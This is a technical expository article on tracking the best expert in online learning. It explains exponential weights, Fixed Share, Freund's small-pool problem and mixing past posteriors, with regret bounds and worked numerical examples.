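# Tracking the best expert when old experts return: Fixed Share, mixing past posteriors and sleeping specialists

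## Prediction with expert advice, and how a good expert is forgotten

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of online learning, the part of machine learning theory in which data arrive one item at a time and an algorithm must predict each item before seeing it. The algorithm, or learner, has no model of its own and relies on n experts, which can be any sources of predictions, such as human forecasters, statistical models or other learning algorithms. The learner merges their predictions into one and tries to do nearly as well over time as the best expert, without knowing beforehand which one that will be. Research on the problem began in the late 1980s. Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, points out that the same theory also covers merging strategies for trading securities.

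In a harder version of the problem, the best expert changes over time, and the new best expert is often one that was best before. Since 1998, researchers have built algorithms for this version mostly by starting from a basic method, exponential weights, and fixing a particular defect in it.

### Rounds, losses and regret

In each of T rounds, the experts announce their predictions, the learner combines them into one prediction, and the outcome is revealed. A loss function then measures how far the learner's prediction and each expert's prediction were from the outcome. The learner sees all these losses, including those of experts whose advice it nearly ignored, and adjusts before the next round. The theory makes no assumption about how the outcomes are generated. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) even allows an adversary to choose them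 to harm the learner.

The most important loss here is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats. A forecaster who gave that outcome probability 0.8 loses 0.22 nats, and one who gave it 0.2 loses 1.61. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a forecaster's total log loss over many rounds is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

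When outcomes are arbitrary, no learner can be guaranteed a small total loss, because the data may be unpredictable. The theory therefore bounds regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparator. The easiest comparator is the single expert with the smallest total loss over all T rounds. A more demanding one is a comparison sequence, in which the analyst picks one expert for each round in hindsight. Three numbers describe such a sequence: its length T, the number k of switches (rounds at which the expert changes), and the size m of its pool, the set of distinct experts in it. The sequence 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 3 has two switches and a pool of two. If the analyst could switch experts in every round, they could always pick the one that happened to do best, and no learner could match the resulting loss, so useful bounds grow with k.

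The learner needs a way to hedge between experts, because the obvious strategy of following whichever expert has the smallest loss so far fails badly. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a counterexample with one expert that always predicts 0 and another that always predicts 1. Ties go to the first expert, and the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. At every odd round the two are tied, so the learner predicts 0, and the outcome is 1. At every even round the second expert leads by one, so the learner predicts 1, and the outcome is 0. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while the better of the two experts is wrong in only about half of them.

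### Exponential weights and Bayes' rule

Exponential weights provides the hedge. The learner keeps a weight wᵢ for each expert i. The weights are positive, sum to one and start at 1/n. After a round in which expert i has suffered loss ℓᵢ, the new weight is

wᵢ′ = wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ e^(−ηℓⱼ)

where η > 0 is the learning rate and the denominator only restores the sum to one. Vovk works through a small case with three experts, yes-or-no predictions, a loss of 1 for each mistake and η = 1. Before any rescaling all three start at weight 1. The first two err in the opening round and fall to 0.37. The first errs again in the next round and falls to 0.14, while the third expert, with no mistake yet, stays at 1.

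Under log loss with η = 1, this update is Bayes' rule. If expert i gave the outcome probability pᵢ, then ℓᵢ = −ln pᵢ and e^(−ℓᵢ) = pᵢ, so the update multiplies each expert's weight by pᵢ and then rescales the weights. A Bayesian turns a prior over hypotheses into a posterior in the same way, so researchers call the updated weights a posterior. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

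A guarantee follows in a few lines, as Foster and Rakhlin show. Let Pᵢ be the product of the probabilities that expert i gave to the T outcomes. The Bayesian learner gave the same outcomes a joint probability of (1/n) Σⱼ Pⱼ. This sum of non-negative terms contains Pᵢ, so the learner's probability is at least Pᵢ/n. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of expert i + ln n

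for every expert i, the best one included. With a thousand experts the regret never exceeds 6.9 nats, whether the run lasts a hundred rounds or a million. The argument uses Bayes' rule purely as arithmetic. No expert has to be right and the data need not be random, which is why Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, call this an individual-sequence result.

The same calculation can go round by round, and in that form it explains more. If the learner gave the outcome probability p, then wᵢ′ = wᵢ pᵢ/p, and so

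learner's loss − loss of expert i = ln(wᵢ′/wᵢ).

So over any stretch of rounds, the learner's excess loss over expert i is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which that expert's weight grew. A weight that starts at 1/n can grow at most n-fold, which gives the ln n bound again. But if the expert's weight is tiny when the stretch begins, it can grow by a much larger factor, and the learner may lose much more than the expert while it does.

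Proofs in this field usually state the identity for a mixture of experts, averaging it over the experts with any comparison weights u that sum to one. The result involves the relative entropy D(u, w) = Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/wᵢ), which measures how far the weights w are from u and is zero only when the two are equal. In each round, the learner's loss exceeds the u-weighted loss of the experts by D(u, w) − D(u, w′). When these differences are summed over the run, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last remain. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) builds its analysis on this cancellation. Comparing the learner with a mixture also tightens the bound when j experts tie for best, because spreading u evenly over them gives ln(n/j) instead of ln n. With a thousand experts and ten tied for best, the learner's loss exceeds theirs by at most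 4.6 nats.

### Losses other than log loss

Much of this carries over to other losses, provided that the learner can merge the experts' predictions cheaply enough. A loss is mixable if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any weights and any expert predictions, the learner can find a single prediction whose loss is at most

−c ln Σᵢ wᵢ e^(−ℓᵢ/c)

whatever the outcome turns out to be. With η = 1/c, the round-by-round identity becomes an inequality: the learner's loss exceeds that of expert i by at most c ln(wᵢ′/wᵢ). The regret against the best expert is then at most c ln n. For log loss c = 1, and the weighted average meets the condition with equality.

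For square loss, (prediction − outcome)² with both numbers between 0 and 1, the constant c depends on how the learner merges the experts' predictions. Bousquet and Warmuth note that plain averaging gives c = 2, while Vovk's slightly more complicated prediction rule gives c = 1/2. With a thousand experts, the regret bound is 13.8 for plain averaging and 3.5 for Vovk's rule. The usual convention is c = 1/2, so each regret bound for square loss is half the corresponding bound for log loss.

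Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, tested the method with eight bookmakers as the experts. They converted the bookmakers' odds into probabilities of a home win, a draw or an away win for 8,999 English football matches over four seasons. They scored forecasts by the Brier loss, which is the squared error summed over the outcomes. They proved a regret bound of ln n for this loss and showed that no algorithm can guarantee less. (With only two outcomes the Brier loss is twice the square loss, which is why c is 1 here and not 1/2.) The learner could therefore never fall more than ln 8, about 2.1, behind the leading bookmaker. Its total loss stayed fairly close to the leader's throughout, although the leader kept changing. On 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers, the learner came closer to its bound.

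Absolute loss, |prediction − outcome|, is not mixable. If two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 1, then whatever the learner predicts, one of the two outcomes gives it a loss of at least 1/2. Mixability would require a loss of at most −c ln((1 + e^(−1/c))/2), which is below 1/2 for every c. The learner exceeds this limit slightly in each such round, and the excesses add up. For losses between 0 and 1 and learning rate η, a standard inequality limits the excess to η/8 per round, so the regret is at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8. This bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln n / 2).

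That choice requires knowing T in advance. A learning rate that decreases over the rounds avoids this, and *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives the resulting bound as √(T ln n). For a thousand experts and ten thousand rounds, the bound is about 263, compared with 6.9 under log loss. The average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, note that no algorithm can improve on the square-root growth for bounded losses in general. A constant bound is also impossible for losses like the absolute loss, because only mixable losses allow regret that stays constant as T grows. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with the proof.

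### Twenty ones, then twenty zeros

All these guarantees compare the learner with one expert over the whole run. An example with two experts and forty rounds shows how uninformative that comparison can be. In every round, the first expert gives the outcome 1 probability 0.8, and the second gives it probability 0.2. The learner starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule.

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. After 20 ones the odds are 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, to one. If only zeros arrive from then on, the second expert predicts better from the first zero, but the odds take 20 zeros to return to even.

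| Zeros seen after the 20 ones | Odds for the first expert | Weight of the second expert | Learner's probability that the next outcome is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^−13 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.000001 | 0.200 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 18 | 16 | 0.059 | 0.235 |
| 19 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 22 | 1/16 | 0.941 | 0.765 |

The learner's forecast hardly moves for about fifteen rounds, then swings toward the second expert's over about the next five. Over the 20 zeros, the learner loses 31.5 nats, while the second expert loses 4.5. A forecaster who ignored both experts and gave each outcome probability one half would have lost 13.9.

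The ln n bound does not reflect this. After 40 rounds, both experts and the learner have the same total loss of 36.7 nats, so the learner's regret against the best single expert is zero. Its regret against the sequence that uses the first expert for 20 rounds and the second for the next 20 is 20 ln 4, or 27.7 nats. By the round-by-round identity, nearly all of this regret comes from the second expert's weight having to grow from 9 × 10^−13 back to one half, a factor whose natural logarithm is 27.0.

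A smaller learning rate η does not help the second expert catch up sooner. Two experts with equal starting weights are level when their total losses are equal, whatever η is, so the second expert still needs 20 zeros. The delay grows with the length of the stretch before it, so after 200 ones the second expert needs 200 zeros. After about 540 ones, a program that stored the weights in double precision, rather than their logarithms, would round the second weight to zero, and no later multiplication could restore it.

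The damage is worse when an old expert returns. If 20 ones are followed by 40 zeros, the weights are exactly what they would have been after 20 zeros alone, because the odds depend only on the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The rounds in which the first expert was better leave no trace in the weights, so when the ones return, it needs another 20 of them to draw level. With many experts, a former leader and an expert that was mediocre throughout likewise end up with the same tiny weight if their total losses are equal.

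Warmuth (2010), in *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates*, attributes both the strength and the weakness of such methods to their speed. Good experts gain weight exponentially fast, but the updates also "wipe out parameters too quickly". One remedy is to put a floor under every weight, as Fixed Share does by giving a little weight back to all the experts after each round. The second expert in the example could then recover within a few zeros. However, a floor that is the same for every expert does not distinguish experts that have predicted well before from those that never have.

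That hardly matters with two experts, but it does with 20,000, because finding the right expert from equal weights can add ln 20,000, or 9.9 nats, to the loss at every switch, while finding it among three known good ones would add only ln 3, or 1.1. Robinson and Herbster see this as a case of a much broader problem in machine learning, that a system has to adapt to new information and still keep what it learned from the old. The same problem appears in neural networks as catastrophic forgetting. A learner that combines experts must move weight quickly to whichever expert is doing well now, but leave enough on earlier leaders for them to come back.

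## Fixed Share (1998): a minimum weight for every expert

Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) began the study of comparators that change during the run. Bousquet and Warmuth credit them with the first bounds against a sequence of experts, and Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, credit them with first considering a learner's regret over a stretch of rounds in the middle of a run. The standard algorithm for the problem, Fixed Share, comes from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, which grew out of a conference paper of the same title by Herbster and Warmuth (1995). Like exponential weights, Fixed Share stores one weight per expert and spends a constant amount of time on each weight in each round. (The 1998 paper also contains a variant, Variable Share, for losses that never exceed one.)

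### The update

After each outcome, the learner computes the posterior weights wᵢ′ exactly as before. It then takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the n experts, so that expert i starts the next round with weight

wᵢ(next round) = (1 − α) wᵢ′ + α/n

The constant α is the switching rate. No weight can fall below α/n, however long an expert predicts badly. Setting α = 0 gives exponential weights. If α = 1, the learner weights all experts equally in every round, regardless of their past losses.

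In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, which Vovk also uses, each expert shares its weight only with the n − 1 others. Only the rate is defined differently, since a rate of α in the formula above is equivalent to a rate of α(n − 1)/n in theirs. The two rates are almost equal with a thousand experts, but with two experts the original rate is half as large.

The two-expert example, with its 20 ones followed by 20 zeros, shows the effect of the minimum weight. Let α be 0.01. During the ones, Bayes' rule cuts the second expert's weight to roughly a quarter in each round, and the sharing step adds back half a percentage point. The two effects balance when the second expert holds 0.67% of the weight. It reaches that level within about seven rounds and stays there however long the ones continue.

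| Zeros seen after the 20 ones | Second expert's weight, exponential weights | Second expert's weight, Fixed Share | Fixed Share's probability that the next outcome is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10^−13 | 0.007 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^−12 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^−11 | 0.117 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^−11 | 0.347 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^−10 | 0.679 | 0.607 |
| 6 | 4 × 10^−9 | 0.965 | 0.779 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.993 | 0.796 |

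The second expert's weight overtakes the first's at the fourth zero, whereas with exponential weights it took 20 zeros for the two to become equal. Over the 20 zeros, the learner loses 9.3 nats instead of 31.5. Its regret over all 40 rounds, against the sequence that switches experts at the right moment, falls from 27.7 nats to 5.7. If the ones come back, the first expert recovers equally fast, because its weight has been kept at the same minimum.

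This protection increases the learner's loss in rounds when the best expert stays the same. While the first expert leads, the learner assigns probability 0.796 to a 1 instead of 0.8, so it loses about 0.005 nats more than the leader in each round. The difference is negligible over 20 rounds but adds up over a long run. With a thousand experts, α = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds in which the same expert is always best, the sharing step can add about 100 nats to the regret, far more than the 6.9 nats added by having to find that expert in the first place.

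The minimum weight also lets an expert recover after assigning probability zero to an outcome that then occurs. Bayes' rule reduces that expert's posterior weight to zero, where it would stay under exponential weights, but Fixed Share gives it weight α/n at the start of the next round.

### The regret bound

The proof needs only the fact that, under log loss, the learner's loss in each round exceeds expert i's by ln(wᵢ′/wᵢ). Under exponential weights, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum of these logarithms over the run, because each posterior weight wᵢ′ becomes the next round's starting weight wᵢ. Under Fixed Share they cancel only approximately, but the sharing formula limits the error by keeping the next starting weight at least (1 − α)wᵢ′ and at least α/n.

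Take a comparison sequence with k switches, which cut the run into k + 1 segments. In a round where the sequence keeps its expert, the first inequality applies, and carrying the weight over from the round before costs at most ln(1/(1 − α)). There are T − 1 − k such rounds. In a round where the sequence switches, the second inequality applies. The new expert starts with at least α/n and can never hold more than the whole weight, so its growth over the segment costs at most ln(n/α). The expert of the first segment starts with 1/n and costs at most ln n. Adding everything up gives

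regret ≤ (k + 1) ln n + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

A larger α makes switches cheaper and quiet rounds dearer. The best compromise is α = k/(T − 1), the proportion of opportunities to switch that the comparison sequence takes. With that choice the bound becomes

regret ≤ (k + 1) ln n + (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1))

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the binary entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event of probability p. The choice presupposes that someone knows k and T beforehand, and researchers have since written many papers on doing without that knowledge.

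The two terms correspond to the two parts of a description of the comparison sequence. Naming one of n experts for each of the k + 1 segments takes (k + 1) ln n nats. Specifying which of the T − 1 possible positions contain the k switches takes at most (T − 1)H(k/(T − 1)) nats. For small k this second term is at most k ln((T − 1)/k) + k, so each switch adds roughly ln n + ln(T/k) + 1 to the regret.

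Suppose there are a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds and ten switches. Naming the experts contributes 76.0 nats to the regret bound and locating the switches contributes 79.1, for a total of 155.1 nats, or about 0.016 per round. A learner could in principle get a slightly better bound by treating every possible sequence with exactly ten switches as an expert and running exponential weights on all of them. There are about 2.7 × 10^66 such sequences, so the bound would be the natural logarithm of that number, 153.0 nats. Fixed Share comes within about two nats of this with only a thousand weights.

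Bousquet and Warmuth prove a more general bound that allows each segment's comparator to be a mixture u of experts and replaces ln n with D(u, 1/n), the relative entropy between u and the uniform weights. The discount for experts that tie for best therefore applies to each segment separately. A mixable loss again multiplies the whole bound by its constant c, so under square loss 155.1 becomes 77.5.

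### Regret on any stretch of rounds

The proof treats each segment separately, which suggests that the guarantee does not depend on the comparison sequence as a whole. Adamskiy and colleagues made this precise by calculating the exact worst case for any interval of rounds. In the notation used here, if the interval has length L and starts after the first round, the learner's loss can exceed that of the best expert on the interval by at most

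ln(n/α) + (L − 1) ln(1/(1 − α + α/n))

and some data make it reach this value. In the worst case, the expert in question gives probability zero to the outcome just before the interval, so that it enters with the minimum weight α/n. All the other experts then give probability zero to every outcome inside the interval. For the 20 zeros in the example, the formula gives 5.4 nats. The actual figure is 4.9, because the second expert was slightly above the floor when the zeros began.

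Adding these worst cases over the k + 1 segments of a comparison sequence gives Herbster and Warmuth's bound. Adamskiy and colleagues conclude that Fixed Share can follow a changing sequence because it can compete with any expert on any interval. They also prove that for any algorithm, some version of Fixed Share, possibly with a switching rate that varies over time, has a worst-case regret at least as low on every interval. The extra loss from the minimum weight is therefore hard to avoid, since a learner that is ready for a new leader at any moment must hold back some weight even in rounds when none appears.

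### A prior over sequences of experts

Herbster and Warmuth presented Fixed Share as an alternative to the Aggregating Algorithm, Vovk's general form of exponential weights. Vovk showed that Fixed Share is a special case of the Aggregating Algorithm, obtained by applying Bayes' rule to sequences of experts, one expert for each round, instead of to single experts.

A Bayesian learner needs a prior probability for each of these sequences. Vovk obtains one by imagining a random process. It picks the first expert at random from all n. After every round it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it draws again from all n, possibly getting the same expert. (Vovk's own process always moves to a different expert, which again only relabels α.) A process like this, in which the next step depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there, is a Markov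 chain. It gives a sequence with k switches the prior probability

(1/n) × (α/n)^k × (1 − α + α/n)^(T − 1 − k)

The three factors are the probabilities of starting with the right expert, of moving to the right expert at each of the k switches, and of staying with the current expert in the other rounds. A Bayesian mixture's loss exceeds that of any member by at most minus the logarithm of that member's prior probability. Taking this logarithm gives Herbster and Warmuth's regret bound, very slightly improved by the extra α/n in the last factor.

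In the two-expert example, each of the two sequences that never switch has prior probability 0.41. The sequence that switches once, at the right round, has only 0.002. After the 20 ones and 20 zeros, that sequence has 60% of the posterior probability. Most of the rest belongs to sequences that switch a round or two too early or too late.

Taken literally, this learner is impossible to run. With a thousand experts and 10,000 rounds there are 10^30,000 sequences, each with a weight of its own. But the learner only ever needs totals. Let Wᵢ be the combined weight of all the sequences that use expert i in the current round. When the outcome arrives, all of these sequences have made the same prediction, so Bayes' rule multiplies them all by the same number pᵢ, the probability that expert i gave to the outcome. The group's total becomes pᵢWᵢ. Each sequence then splits into n continuations, one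 for each expert that might come next. The process keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise chooses uniformly, so the new total for expert i is

(1 − α) pᵢWᵢ + (α/n) Σⱼ pⱼWⱼ

Dividing each total by the sum of all the totals gives the Fixed Share update. The n weights that Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm stores therefore exactly summarize the exponentially many weights on sequences. The grouping works because the process is a Markov chain. Two sequences that use the same expert now have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, whatever experts they used earlier, so the learner does not need to track them separately.

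Koolen and de Rooij's *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) turned this observation into a general method for designing such algorithms. It describes a prior over expert sequences as a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain that has unobserved states and generates an output at each step. Here each state records which expert is in charge. The forward algorithm, a long-established statistical method for computing with these models, passes weight along the arrows of a diagram from each round's states to the next round's. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows in the diagram.

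Drawing Fixed Share with an arrow from every expert to every other would take about n² arrows per round, or a million for a thousand experts. Koolen and de Rooij instead route all switches through a single extra state that makes no prediction. Each expert sends a fraction α of its weight to this state, which divides what it receives among the experts. This takes about 3n arrows per round, or 3,000 for a thousand experts. The extra state doesn't record which expert the weight came from, so it is convenient to let a switch land on the same expert again.

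Koolen and de Rooij judge a prior by its running time and its loss bound, so it does not have to describe anyone's beliefs. They point out that the experts do not usually generate the data, so there is no true sequence of experts for the learner to discover. They add that a mixture of sequences can often predict much better than any single sequence in it, because in a given round an average of several experts may be closer to the truth than any one of them.

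### Restarting a learner in every round

Another way to cope with change is to start again. An exponential-weights learner that began at the first zero would have no ones to unlearn. Nobody knows in advance when to restart, but a learner can start a new copy of itself in every round and use the results to decide which copies to trust. Hazan and Seshadhri developed this idea in the 2000s under the name Follow the Leading History.

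The method starts a new exponential-weights learner every round, with equal weights on all n experts, and keeps all the earlier ones running. A top-level learner keeps a weight for each of these learners and takes the weighted average of their forecasts. After the outcome, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, multiplies them all by 1 − α and gives the remaining α to the newest learner.

The method always puts the same total weight on each expert as Fixed Share, and therefore makes the same predictions, even though it maintains t separate learners in round t. Adamskiy and colleagues proved this for a finite set of experts. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, June 2025) extended the proof to learners that choose from a continuous space of parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression.

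The argument is by induction over rounds. Suppose that at the start of a round, each expert's total weight across all the copies equals its Fixed Share weight. Updating the copies' weights and the experts' weights inside each copy is the same as applying Bayes' rule once to pairs of a copy and an expert. This multiplies the weight of every pair containing expert i by the same factor, so expert i's total weight changes exactly as in the first half of the Fixed Share update. Scaling the old copies' weights by 1 − α and adding a new copy with weight α, spread equally over the n experts, then reproduces the second half.

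In the example, the copy that started in the first round holds 90% of the top-level weight after the 20 ones. After ten zeros, its share has fallen to about 0.01%, and the copy that started at the first zero, which has received only zeros, holds 57%.

With a finite set of experts, there is no reason to run the restarts, because n weights give the same result. Restarts become useful in a continuous space, where the learner's weights under Fixed Share form a probability distribution over all possible parameters. Mixing in the starting distribution after every round soon gives the learner's distribution a complicated shape. But with squared loss and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) starting distribution, each restarted copy keeps a Gaussian distribution, which a few numbers describe completely. Zhang and colleagues can therefore calculate the mixture exactly, with the amount of computation per round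 growing in proportion to the number of rounds so far.

They also use Fixed Share to improve regret bounds against a comparator that drifts through d-dimensional space. For losses such as squared and logistic loss, earlier bounds grew as d^(10/3), and theirs grow as d. They analyze the Fixed Share update directly, and the restarts are a way to carry it out.

### What a return costs

The main weakness of Fixed Share, which all these descriptions show, is that it gives a former leader the same minimum weight as any other expert. In the restart version, a new copy begins with equal weights on all the experts, whatever happened before. In Koolen and de Rooij's diagram, the extra state doesn't record which experts the weight passing through it came from. The prior gives a sequence that goes from expert 3 to expert 7 and back to expert 3 the same probability as one that goes from 3 to 7 to 12.

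A former leader keeps an advantage briefly, because its weight takes time to fall. With a thousand experts, α = 0.001 and a rival that gives each outcome four times the former leader's probability, this takes about ten rounds. If the former leader returns after that, the learner has to raise its weight from about one in a million, just as it would for an expert that had never led. This can add ln(n/α) = 13.8 nats to the learner's loss, of which ln n = 6.9 nats comes from finding the expert among the thousand.

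In the earlier calculation with ten switches, identifying the experts for the eleven segments added at most 76 nats to the learner's loss. If the segments alternate between two experts, nine of them return to an expert the learner has already found, and those nine account for about 62 of the 76 nats.

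## Freund's problem and mixing past posteriors (2000–2002)

In 2000, the computer scientist Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could switch back to an earlier expert with less regret than it took to find that expert the first time. In his problem, the comparison sequence switches k times but stays within a pool of m of the n experts, where m is much smaller than both n and k, so most switches return to an expert that has been best before. The learner does not know which experts are in the pool, and Freund wanted an efficient algorithm whose regret would still be lower when the pool is small.

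Bousquet and Warmuth presented a solution at a conference in 2001 and published the full paper a year later. Their algorithm, mixing past posteriors (MPP), differs from Fixed Share in one step. It divides the fraction α among the experts in proportion to the weights they held in earlier rounds, rather than equally, so former leaders get most of it.

### Counting the comparison sequences

The regret that Freund hoped for comes from counting the sequences the learner has to compete with. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, do this one factor at a time. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m experts out of n, and C(T − 1, k) ways to place k switches in the T − 1 gaps between rounds. The sequence can start with any of the m experts, and at each switch it can move to any of the other m − 1. Multiplying gives

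C(n, m) × C(T − 1, k) × m (m − 1)^k

This overstates the number of sequences, because a sequence that doesn't use every expert in its pool is counted under several pools. The error is small when k is much larger than m. For example, with a pool of three experts and ten switches, there are 3,072 ways to assign experts to the segments, and only six of them use fewer than three experts.

The target is the logarithm of this count, which is the regret bound for exponential weights run on all these sequences. Under log loss, no learner can guarantee appreciably less. To see why, suppose there are n possible outcomes and expert i always gives probability one to outcome i. Each comparison sequence then predicts a different sequence of outcomes perfectly. The learner's probabilities for these outcome sequences sum to at most one, so if there are N of them, at least one has probability at most 1/N.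 If that one occurs, the learner has loss at least ln N and the matching comparison sequence has zero loss.

When m is much smaller than n and k, and k is much smaller than T, the target is roughly

m ln(n/m) + k ln(T/k) + k ln m

The three terms correspond to choosing the pool, placing the switches and choosing an expert from the pool for each segment. Fixed Share's bound has nearly the same middle term, but the bound also includes ln n for every segment. In the earlier example with a thousand experts, 10,000 rounds and ten switches, the logarithm of the count was 153 nats. If the sequence uses only three experts, it falls to 104 nats. Identifying the expert at each additional switch to one already in the pool then takes ln 2 = 0.7 nats instead of 6.9.

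### Freund's direct algorithm

Fixed Share can merge all sequences that use the same expert in the current round because they have the same possible continuations. This is no longer true when the pool is limited to m experts. If m = 3, a sequence that has already used experts 3, 7 and 12 cannot switch to expert 20, but one that has used only 3 and 12 can. The learner would have to keep separate totals for different pools.

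Freund's own algorithm, which Bousquet and Warmuth describe, does exactly that. It runs a separate copy of Fixed Share on every set of m experts, treats each copy as an expert, and combines the copies by exponential weights. One copy has the right pool. Competing with that copy adds ln C(n, m) to the regret, and the copy itself has the Fixed Share bound for m experts, so

regret ≤ ln C(n, m) + (k + 1) ln m + (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1))

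In the example this comes to 110 nats, close to the target of 104. However, the algorithm stores m weights for each of the C(n, m) pools. With a thousand experts, that is about 500 million weights for pools of three and 2.6 × 10^24 for pools of ten. When Freund posed his question, he already had the regret bound and wanted an algorithm that was computationally practical.

### Finding the best sequence in hindsight is NP-complete

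Bousquet and Warmuth proved that finding the best sequence that uses only a limited pool of experts is NP-complete, even with all the data in hand, which gave reason to doubt that such an algorithm existed. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them.

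The proof starts from three-dimensional matching, a known NP-complete problem. Given three sets of q elements each and a list of triples, each containing one element from each set, the problem is to decide whether some q of the triples cover every element exactly once. Bousquet and Warmuth turn each of the 3q elements into a round and each triple into an expert whose yes-or-no predictions are right only in the three rounds for its elements. They then ask whether some sequence of experts from a pool of size m = q makes no mistakes, allowing k = 3q − 1 switches, enough to change experts after every round.

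With q = 2, the sets {w₁, w₂}, {r₁, r₂} and {s₁, s₂} give six rounds. Three triples give three experts:

| Expert | Round 1 (w₁) | Round 2 (w₂) | Round 3 (r₁) | Round 4 (r₂) | Round 5 (s₁) | Round 6 (s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (w₁, r₁, s₂) | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| B = (w₂, r₂, s₁) | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| C = (w₁, r₂, s₁) | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

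The sequence A, B, A, B, B, A makes no mistakes, and the triples A and B form a matching. No other pair works. In general, each expert is right in three rounds, so q experts can cover all 3q rounds only if no two are right in the same round. A sequence with no mistakes that uses at most q experts therefore exists exactly when a matching does, so a fast way to find such sequences would also solve the matching problem quickly.

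The hard part is choosing the pool. Once the pool is known, dynamic programming, which builds the best sequence round by round, finds the answer quickly. For a fixed m, one could try every pool in time that grows roughly as n^m. The problem becomes formally intractable when the pool grows with the size of the input, as it does in this proof.

### Why this does not limit online learners

Bousquet and Warmuth wrote that they did not know how to turn this result into a lower bound on the loss of online algorithms. An online learner only has to keep its total loss within the regret bound. It doesn't have to identify the best sequence or decide whether a perfect one exists. The bound is trivial to meet on the inputs that the proof constructs. With q = 100, there are 300 rounds, and a learner that ignores the experts and gives each outcome probability one half loses 208 nats. The counting target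 for a pool of 100 and 299 switches is more than 1,370 nats, so this learner meets it without learning anything about the matching.

Repeating each round many times would not help, even though it would make the target harder to meet. As long as each element belongs to some triple, the learner can predict well by using more than q experts, so its low loss would not show that q experts are enough.

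Koolen and colleagues point out that computing the exact Bayesian mixture over all sequences that use a limited pool of experts is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. If each expert gives probability one to its own prediction, the mixture gives the observed outcomes a positive probability exactly when some such sequence has made no mistakes. Computing that probability would therefore answer the question of whether such a sequence exists. But a learner can use a different mixture that is easier to compute and nearly as good.

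To prove a computational lower bound for online learning, researchers need a construction in which achieving low regret would reveal the solution to a hard problem. Assos and colleagues found one in 2026 for learners that choose from a continuous set of decisions. They based it on detecting a planted structure in random data, which researchers conjecture to be hard on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones. For a finite list of experts, Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm is efficient and gets close to the counting target.

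### The mixing update

MPP uses weights from different rounds. Let wᵢ(t) be expert i's weight at the start of round t, and wᵢ′(t) its posterior weight after that round's outcome. The equal starting weights count as the posterior for round 0, so wᵢ′(0) = 1/n.

In round t the learner predicts with the weights wᵢ(t), sees the outcome and computes the posterior weights wᵢ′(t) exactly as in exponential weights, a step that Bousquet and Warmuth call the loss update. It then forms the weights for the next round by mixing all the posteriors so far:

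wᵢ(t + 1) = βₜ₊₁(0) wᵢ′(0) + βₜ₊₁(1) wᵢ′(1) + … + βₜ₊₁(t) wᵢ′(t)

The coefficients β are non-negative and sum to one. They are the same for every expert and do not depend on the data. The latest posterior normally gets weight 1 − α, and the remaining α goes to the earlier ones. If all α goes to posterior zero, the update is Fixed Share.

Suppose there are a thousand experts and α = 0.001, and that whichever expert leads gives each outcome four times the probability that the others do. Expert A leads for 200 rounds, expert B leads for the next 200, and then A returns. Under Fixed Share, A restarts from a weight of about one in a million. If MPP instead mixes all earlier posteriors equally, A restarts from about 0.0005, because it held almost all the weight in nearly half of the 400 rounds and so its average past weight is nearly one half. This is about 500 times its weight under Fixed Share,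 which saves about 6.2 of the 6.9 nats needed to find one expert among a thousand.

An expert that has never led carried more than negligible weight only in the first few rounds, before the learner found A. By round 400 the mixing step therefore gives it only about 10^−8 of the weight, whereas Fixed Share would give it 10^−6. If it now became the best expert, the learner would take longer to find it than with Fixed Share.

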